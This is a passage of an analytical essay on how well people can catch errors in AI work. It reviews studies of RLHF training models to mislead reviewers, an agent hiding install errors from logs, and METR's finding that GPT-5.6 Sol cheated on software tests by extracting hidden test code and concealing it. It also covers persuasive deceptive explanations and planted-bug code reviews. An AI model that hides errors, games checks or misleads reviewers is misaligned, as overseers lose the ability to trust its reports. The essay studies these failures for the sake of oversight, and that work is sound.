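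People can therefore get good results from an honest generator even if they miss many of its mistakes, as long as it makes few. By a similar estimate, people in Berger and colleagues' data ended up right in a little over 70% of cases, mostly because their own first answers were usually right. The AI's advice added only a few percentage points. Lean proofs can give stronger assurance, and perhaps experts who already know the question well can too. Honest mistakes are also easier to recover from. Once the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was found, the company could also withdraw the two papers that depended on it, and nobody had reason to think the model had hidden its other errors more carefully.

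## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead?

Most of the AI systems whose work people review have already been trained to produce outputs that people rate highly. If that training makes the remaining errors harder to notice, a reviewer's record of catching honest mistakes will overstate how well she catches these errors, even though nobody set out to deceive her.

### How rewarding approval favours hidden errors

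In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same request. A reward model scores them by predicting which ones reviewers would prefer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A flaw lowers the score only if reviewers would notice it. When every answer is flawed, the best-scoring one is usually the one whose flaw is hardest to see, so training makes that flaw more common. Picking the best-scoring of many outputs also favors hard-to-see flaws, even without any training.

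How much this matters depends on how easily the model can do the work properly. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and the score is the chance that a reviewer approves a program, which is 100% for sound programs, 10% for programs with an obvious flaw and 90% for programs with a hidden flaw. Training multiplies the frequency of sound programs by about 148, of programs with an obvious flaw by 1.6 and of programs with a hidden flaw by 90, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%.

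| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Easy task, after training | 90% | under 1% | 9% | 86% |
| Hard task, before training | 2% | 88% | 10% | 18% |
| Hard task, after training | 22% | 11% | 67% | 79% |

The miss rate rises sharply on both tasks. On the easy task, reviewers still accept fewer flawed programs, down from 12 to 8 per hundred written, because the model mostly learns to write correct programs. On the hard task, the number they accept rises from 18 to 61, because hiding flaws is the easiest way for the model to win approval.

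More training would eventually help even on the hard task, because sound programs still score slightly higher than programs with hidden flaws. But if reviewers also reject 15% of sound programs, perhaps because the correct solution is long and hard to follow, programs with hidden flaws score higher and more training produces more of them.

### When the reviewer sees only part of the work

A reviewer may also miss a flaw because she never sees the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a reviewer reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log then contains nothing about a package, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

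Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the user, not attempting one is worth 0, and a failed one is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then has to work out what went wrong. If half of all attempts fail, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average when the agent leaves errors in the log and 0 when it hides them.

But if the reviewer thinks a silent log has only a 25% chance of concealing a failure, she values silence at −1.5, so the agent that hides errors looks worth 2.25 to her and gets the better rating. She would prefer the honest agent only if she believed that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure.

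Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average value as it appears to the reviewer. The gap between them is the average amount by which she overestimates outcomes, E⁺, minus the average amount by which she underestimates them, E⁻:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Training on her feedback favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs. Unless the same behaviour is best on both measures, the best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. She therefore overestimates the agent more, underestimates it less, or both.

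They call the first result "deceptive inflation", and their definition doesn't require intent by the agent. The second can be harmful when the agent sacrifices real value to make a good impression. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The proof concerns the behaviour that would score best given unlimited feedback, so it doesn't estimate how far ordinary training moves a model toward that behaviour. The problem would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the agent behaves and drew the right conclusions from a silent log, though Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

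The researchers also tried building the reviewer's beliefs into the training, in four small simulated cases. The agent learned the truly best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the agent can't learn from the reviewer's ratings that she prefers it not to suppress them.

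### An experiment with real reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The researchers used two tasks for which they already knew the right answers.

The first was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes with the passage and the model's argument to decide which answer was right. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage that long, so the reviewers had to rely heavily on the argument.

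The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

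Wen and colleagues used cheaper stand-ins for the reviewers during training. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests, because reviewers in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Passing these tests correlated with a reviewer's verdict almost as strongly as another reviewer's verdict did (0.59 against 0.63).

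Training barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their outputs more often.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

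The paper's abstract reports that the miss rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in each case. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The reviewers didn't put in less effort either. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

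On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its clear structure let reviewers see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. Reviewers struggled to follow it but accepted it after it passed the three tests they wrote.

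On QuALITY, the trained model got better at inventing evidence. In an argument about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. It also argued more consistently. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Some of the rise in the miss rate may therefore come from better writing in general, which would make right answers more convincing too.

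As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for being correct. The models were right more often, and the miss rate rose much less. For QuALITY, the control doesn't show whether the first models had learned reviewers' weaknesses or just how to write, because rewarding the right answer doesn't train a model to improve its argument. The control is better evidence for APPS. The model that had to pass every test left reviewers more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

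They also tried to catch the trained model's errors with a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model they had deliberately trained to write it under certain conditions. The probe separated good from bad code almost perfectly for that model, but did little better than chance on the APPS model. We would expect this result if training had favoured hidden errors without the model representing them as deception, but the probe might also have been measuring the wrong thing.

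### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that bugs may have produced much of this result. While reproducing the experiment to build on it, they noticed that the starting model for QuALITY answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which led them to read the code.

They found that the reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. Wen and colleagues' own list of training inputs is consistent with this, since it doesn't include the passage.

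The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. In those cases, the model could do little except guess and then argue for its guess.

The APPS code had a milder version of this flaw. It cut off the descriptions of about a third of the coding problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that reviewers found hard to read.

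Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY training with the ChatbotArena reward. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

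They also tried the new model and prompts with the passages still missing or cut short. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, but changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the original decline.

They accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they think this has already happened in products that companies trained on feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters. But they object that this experiment shows little about how strongly standard RLHF produces the effect, and that its numbers are probably inflated.

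Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to read a long text. They said that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still describe the deception as unintended because they never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

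The reply is reasonable about the reward models, since their own reviewers couldn't read the whole passage either. It is weaker for the model in training, because hiding the passage from that model doesn't imitate any weakness of a reviewer and leaves the model unable to work out the answer. The QuALITY results therefore show what happens when a model can't do a task and the reward can't detect that, which is a more extreme version of the hard task in the example above. Companies wouldn't normally train a chatbot to answer reading questions without the passage, but AI systems may well face other tasks that they can't do and reviewers can't check. The plan to have AI do alignment research would depend on recognising such cases.

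The rerun also has a gap, because Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the new model's answers. They showed that the model was right more often, but a miss rate can rise while accuracy improves, as it does on the easy task in the example. Nobody knows whether the 28% of answers the model still got wrong had become more convincing.

They didn't retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of that result. The control also suggests that it doesn't, assuming Wen and colleagues used the same length limits for it, because the model that had to pass every test didn't mislead reviewers as much. So the APPS result is the best evidence left from the original paper, though it comes from ten reviewers, one fairly small model and a reward that checked very little. The statistical evidence for the rise in reviewers' error rates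 is also weak (p = 0.049).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support for the idea that training on human approval can teach models to mislead. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, well more than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading. These results don't measure how often checkers miss errors.

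I would be surprised if the incentive had no effect in practice, given the proof and the programming result. But the 24-point figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF, and no experiment here provides a better one.

### Stronger models and fixed tests

Errors can also become harder to catch just because models improve. In October 2026, Iyengar compared 17 models' wrong solutions to problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A larger set of tests identified which programs were wrong, and Iyengar measured how many of those the benchmark's original tests had accepted. They accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The original tests tended to accept a larger share of wrong programs from more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ten models on another set of programming problems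 showed nearly the same pattern.

This comparison could have the same result even if developers hadn't trained the models against these tests. A weak model's wrong program often fails on the simplest input, whereas a strong model's may fail only in a rare case that the original tests don't cover.

Strong models also write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and correct programs always pass. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, but only about 3% of the strong model's. A user would be better off with the strong model, even though each of its wrong programs is twenty times as likely to pass the tests.

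For checks that give a score, adjusting the passing mark may solve the problem. Iyengar studied 19 reward models that judged answers to mathematics problems. With a fixed passing mark, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models more often than from the weaker. When he set the mark separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. The stronger model had been getting higher scores whether its answers were right or wrong. Developers can't make this adjustment to a test that a program either passes or fails, so they would have to write more tests.

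### Models that exploit the check

Current models also find ways to pass a check without doing the work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

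METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scores these attempts, and METR considers none of the values reliable. Counting a cheated task as solved gives a higher estimate than counting it as failed, so a developer who looked only at test results could greatly overestimate the model.

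This evidence is about automatic tests and doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat. Approval from human raters may have played no part, and METR notes that the prompts in its set-up can also affect how often a model cheats. But the model clearly does more than make innocent mistakes that happen to pass the tests. The Decoder reports that it also tried to hide what it had done, which would bring it closer to a deceptive generator.

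METR could count only the cheating that its checks caught. If a later model has a lower detected rate, METR will have to find out whether that model cheats less or hides its cheating better.

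## Do persuasive explanations make people worse at spotting wrong answers?

Leike and his co-authors suggested in 2018 that when people can't judge an answer alone, the AI should also explain it. But a deceptive AI would write explanations designed to get its answer accepted. Several research teams have simulated this by having an AI argue for answers the researchers knew were wrong.

### False headlines

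In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested 1,192 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI then gave its verdict, and the person could change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation.

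GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers got deceptive ones by having it continue from a false headline followed by "This is TRUE because", or a true headline followed by "This is FALSE because". One true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that he had only visited troops in Germany who might later go to Poland. The intent to deceive came from the researchers, not GPT-3. They also kept only the most relevant and least repetitive explanations.

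People rated headlines 14 percentage points less accurately after reading the AI's deceptive explanations than before they saw any AI output. Accuracy here means how close a rating came to the truth, so people didn't necessarily misjudge 14% more headlines. The drop includes the effect of the AI's wrong verdict as well as its explanation, because people gave their first ratings without AI.

The wrong verdict accounted for roughly 70% of the combined shift in headline ratings, and the deceptive explanation for 30%. The verdict alone raised ratings of false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.72. Adding the explanation moved them another 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions. With trivia, the explanation made no detectable difference beyond the verdict.

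Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or more emotional. A simpler explanation is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who starts by rating a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't show that the deceptive arguments were better.

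The personal traits measured mostly didn't protect people from being misled. People who scored well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not significantly harder to mislead. People who trusted AI more followed wrong verdicts more readily, but trust made no significant further difference when the verdict came with an explanation. People who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps from overconfidence.

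People were better at resisting deceptive explanations with bad logic, meaning ones that wouldn't support the verdict even if every word were true. For example, the explanation for a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" said only that Planned Parenthood would launch a bus tour with a different name. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation had such a gap, although the researchers found no significant effect for true headlines. This is limited comfort, since a more capable model would presumably leave fewer gaps.

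At least one of the trivia questions may also be mislabeled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used the same labels, anyone who accepted that explanation was right but was counted as deceived.

### Trust in wrong exam answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer model and harder questions. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online job platform, and gave each person 40 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question came with an AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation. Ten answers were right, and thirty were wrong with explanations that argued for them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each answer and said what they had based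 the rating on, but they didn't choose answers themselves.

People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their trust on a seven-point scale averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers present this as their main result, but it leaves out the cases where people relied on something else, such as their own knowledge. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more, which is still a small difference.

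The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Cases | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.5 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
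| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

On hard questions, and in medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. This counts against the premise that checking is easier than doing, because people most need an AI for hard questions. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than people who relied on the explanation did, but they trusted wrong answers about as much (4.47 against 4.53). This gives little support to the researchers' claim that prior knowledge can make people less accepting of wrong answers.

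Every answer came with an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much of this the explanations caused. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so a wrong answer to a hard medical question might have seemed as good as the right one even without an explanation. Trust ratings are also different from decisions, since someone who rates a wrong answer 4.5 out of 7 might still reject it if a mistake would have consequences for her.

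Explanations that read like neutral expert advice tended to keep more of readers' trust than flattering or emotional ones, so reviewers can't assume deceptive explanations will sound like a sales pitch. Fan and colleagues had also used AI judges to rate how trustworthy each explanation seemed and dropped the lowest-rated ones, which is a mild form of selecting outputs for approval.

People with bachelor's or master's degrees trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points for people with less formal education. The difference was 0.14 points for the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, and 1.07 for people over 65, though that group was small.

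The researchers also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. These people gave wrong answers a fairly high average rating of 4.61, but they gave right answers 5.78, a larger difference than in any other trust group. For checking, this difference matters more than the high rating for wrong answers. If a reviewer rates everything generously, a developer can require a higher rating before accepting an answer, as with the reward models whose passing marks Iyengar adjusted, but this doesn't help if the reviewer rates right and wrong answers alike.

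### Explanations of ordinary predictions

Persuasive explanations seem to have done little harm in a May 2026 study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues). The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person, such as age and hours of study, and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters for incomes.

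A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extremely persuasive explanations, the researchers told GPT-4o to write in the style of propaganda and use logical fallacies. The explanations supported the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong.

Average accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. It was smaller for extreme explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Extreme explanations also made people slower to decide.

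Some people did better than the AI by overruling it when it was wrong. In the groups given a bare prediction or a neutral explanation, 49 of 160 people did this, compared with 37 of 160 in the two groups given persuasive explanations. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it is only a hint that persuasion makes people worse at catching errors.

Steady average accuracy is compatible with a higher miss rate. Let p be the share of predictions that are right. Suppose that explanations make people follow right predictions a percentage points more often, and wrong ones b points more often. When there are only two possible answers, following a right prediction makes a person right and following a wrong one makes her wrong, so:

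change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

If the AI is right 70% of the time, a is 3 and b is 7, the change in accuracy is 2.1 − 2.1 = 0, even though people accept wrong predictions 7 points more often. If they reacted the same way to an AI that always argued for a wrong answer, p would be 0 and their accuracy would fall by 7 points.

Marusich and colleagues found signs of this when they analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People given explanations followed wrong predictions more often than people without them, and the increase was as large as for right predictions, or in some cases larger. The analysis was exploratory, with 80 people per kind of explanation, so it can't settle how large b is. But b is the number that matters for a deceptive generator, and average accuracy doesn't show it.

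The two studies also measured harm against different baselines. Danry and colleagues found their 14-point loss by comparing people's performance after reading deceptive explanations with their performance before any feedback. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations with a prediction alone, which already influences people. The closest comparison in Danry and colleagues' study is the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong verdict, which was moderate for headlines and undetectable for trivia. The evidence that a confident wrong answer misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that a persuasive argument for it misleads them further.

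### Persuasion without an answer key

Current AI systems can persuade people of other things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who each held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, the persuader tried to raise people's agreement with a British policy proposal.

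Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and stood to win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

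These results don't give a miss rate, because changing your mind about a policy or giving more to charity isn't necessarily a mistake. Even on a question with a right answer, a skilled persuader could be arguing for the truth. By a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading helps less in a review, because the engineer approves the password program once, soon after reading the case for it.

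An automated system checked the many factual claims in the conversations against web searches. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. But nobody had asked people to check the claims, so these results don't show how well they could spot inaccurate ones if they tried.

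The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. This suggests that limiting how much an AI can say in defence of its work might help a reviewer. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

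### Whether reviewers would do better

Almost all the participants in these experiments were laypeople, and the researchers gave them little reason to be suspicious. Danry and colleagues told participants only at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the study by Fan and colleagues, three quarters of the answers were wrong, yet average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the study, so most participants apparently didn't realize how often the answers were wrong. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues had the best chance to adjust, because they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

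The participants who judged headlines and exam questions also had only the statement or question and their own knowledge to check the AI's claims against. In an older experiment, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people a text to read and asked them questions about it, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some saw explanations written by ChatGPT, some saw the text with the supposedly relevant words highlighted, and some saw no explanation.

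The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how well people did, and people rated explanations of wrong answers as less helpful than explanations of right ones. This is encouraging for cases where people can consult the source. But nobody had designed these explanations to persuade, and a short passage that contains the answer is much easier to check than ten thousand lines of code. People who trusted the AI less did better, as one would expect when half of its answers are wrong.

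Many participants in online studies may barely read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. In one of the AI's explanations, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. However, the researchers think they hid the instruction too well, and participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help.

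Experiments with online participants may understate how much a persuasive explanation affects someone who reads it closely. They may also overstate the danger for a professional, who has more time and more to lose. It is hard to say which of these errors matters more, and none of these experiments tested professionals on work in their own field.

Spillner and colleagues also found that people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first answer. In the trial with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone. A deceptive generator could benefit from this, because reviewers would scrutinise it least when it supported a mistake they had already made. The data that Berger and colleagues analysed included some shared mistakes like this, though nobody had arranged them.

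The AI systems in these experiments were also limited, because they couldn't learn which explanations had fooled a particular person, and they got only one attempt for headlines and exam questions. The people had no AI helper to warn them about flaws and no second AI to argue for the opposite answer. A reviewer like the engineer can also run the program instead of relying on the argument. A persuasive explanation could still convince her that the configuration file isn't worth opening, but these experiments didn't measure how explanations affect what people decide to check.

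## Can expert reviewers find flaws that an expert has hidden in code?

The closest human parallel to an AI that tries to mislead its checker comes from software security, where a skilled programmer may try to get a flaw past skilled colleagues. Voting machine researchers have thought about this case more than most, because one dishonest programmer could change an election result.

In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) at Rice University describe a course assignment on hiding and finding flaws in electronic voting software. They concluded that bugs are easy to introduce into such a system and hard to detect in an audit. Students are a weak substitute for professional reviewers, though, and three years later two researchers at Berkeley ran a smaller test with experts both hiding and looking for the flaws.

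### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee, then a doctoral student, wrote a program called Pvote for voting machines. He wanted other people to be able to verify it, so he kept it to 460 lines and used only a restricted part of the programming language Python. In 2007, five reviewers spent a total of about 90 hours on it and found no bugs. They had a document explaining in detail why Yee believed the program was secure, and he was there to answer their questions.

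This could mean that Pvote had no bugs or that the reviewers couldn't see them. To help find out which, Yee and David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, planted three bugs, which they rated "easy", "medium" and "hard". They told the reviewers that at least one bug was in a particular stretch of 100 lines. (Researchers later tested AI critics with planted bugs too.)

Yee also warned the reviewers to treat him and Wagner as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, and unlike a real saboteur, the two promised to answer truthfully whenever the reviewers could in principle check the answer themselves, for instance about how Python behaves.

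The reviewers spent about 20 hours on this part, and nobody found the hard bug. This is the result that matters for the worst case, because a saboteur who knew which of the three bugs was hardest to find would have planted only that one.

The reviewers said the work was tiring. They also found it hard to distrust Yee in person, even though he had told them to. An AI that patiently answers questions about its own code might also be hard to distrust, but this test can't show that.

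In December 2013, Wagner invited the public to look for a bug in a reconstructed copy of the code. In his instructions, which Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints, he stressed that he and Yee had added the bug as an afterthought to code designed to be verifiable. This strongly favoured the original reviewers, because someone who writes a whole program with a flaw in mind has far more freedom to hide it.

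Wagner also held back part of Yee's security document because it contained the original code. Anyone who compared the two versions by computer would have quickly found the bug that the experts couldn't find in 20 hours. When an AI has just written a program, reviewers have no trusted copy to compare it with.

One missed bug is weak evidence of the miss rate for hard bugs. A team that catches half of all hard bugs would miss any particular one half of the time. These five reviewers might also have found the bug with another day. Yee and Wagner tested only three bugs, and other researchers might have separated "medium" from "hard" differently.

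The reviewers spent about 12 minutes per line in both parts, with 90 hours for 460 lines in the first and 20 hours for 100 lines in the second. In the second part, they also already knew the program and knew that there was something to find. If they could still miss a bug, their failure to find one in the original program is weak evidence that it contained no bug that hard to find.

Suppose someone thought before the review that the original had a 10% chance of containing such a bug, and that the reviewers would miss it 80% of the time. Their clean verdict should lower that 10% only to about 8%. The main reason to trust Pvote would still be that Yee wanted it to work, and a reviewer can't assume that about a deceptive generator.

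### Twelve minutes a line

The engineer who approves the password program reads 10,000 lines in two days, or about six seconds per line. At the rate of the Pvote review, she would need 2,000 hours, a full working year, to check a program she could have written herself in several weeks.

Checking code for a well-hidden flaw can take longer than writing the code, which is a problem for anyone who takes "easier" to mean "quicker". The Pvote reviewers spent that extra time and still missed the hard bug. Comparing the times somewhat overstates how hard checking is, because most lines in an ordinary program can't do much damage and don't need 12 minutes each. But a reviewer has to know which lines those are, and a deceptive AI would try to put the flaw where she thinks it can't matter.

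The Pvote review was far from ordinary practice for commercial voting software. In 2007, the security researcher Matt Blaze led a team of eight, including Yee, that examined the source code of voting machines made by the company Sequoia. They had less than two months to review over 800,000 lines. Even if everyone had worked 60 hours a week, they would have had under 20 seconds per line. At 12 minutes per line, the job would have taken one person 80 years of full-time work.

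Blaze's team found serious weaknesses all the same, but that is much easier than showing that nobody has planted anything.

AI auditors may eventually provide the review time that human reviewers lack, and do so cheaply. But in an April 2026 benchmark of sabotaged machine-learning code, the best AI auditor scored 0.77 at detecting sabotage and people with AI help scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5.

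### The "hypocrite commits"

The Pvote reviewers knew that someone had planted a bug. Most reviewers at work have no such warning, and in 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tried to find out how that affects review. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the kernel's developers, and the maintainers of the relevant part decide whether to accept it.

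Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, claimed that a malicious outsider could get serious security flaws into the kernel this way. They called such patches "hypocrite commits", because each one fixes a small problem while causing a worse one. (A commit is a change recorded in a program's history.)

After other researchers objected to their work, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they had sent maintainers three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainers not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. None of the flawed patches entered the code.

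The researchers hadn't asked the maintainers for permission. In an April 2021 open letter, reproduced in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, they explained that asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout. That was a real scientific difficulty, but the maintainers hadn't agreed to be test subjects, and some were volunteers whose time the study wasted. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

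According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated and found that maintainers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended.

The two sides disagree on how many patches there were. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, quotes the board's timeline, which lists five patches that the researchers sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. In an exchange with Cook (2021), who had posted the board's report, Lu counted four, the first on 9 August, and said that one was valid. That leaves three flawed patches, the same number as in the earlier clarifications. But according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*, the researchers'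 own paper had acknowledged five invalid patches.

The board is right that none of the flawed patches reached users, which is what matters most to them. Lu's team also told Cook that the board's findings were comprehensive, apart from one overlooked email account, and didn't dispute its verdict on the reviewers.

Still, it is generous to count an ignored patch as a success for the reviewers. A maintainer who never answers an email hasn't noticed the flaw in the patch, and might accept the same patch if someone sends it again. If Wu and Lu's description is accurate, at least one maintainer missed a flaw and approved the patch, though the researchers then stopped it. Other developers might have caught that flaw before a release, but nobody can know because the researchers always stepped in first. The study covers only three to five patches, with no agreed outcome for each, so it can't give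 a miss rate.

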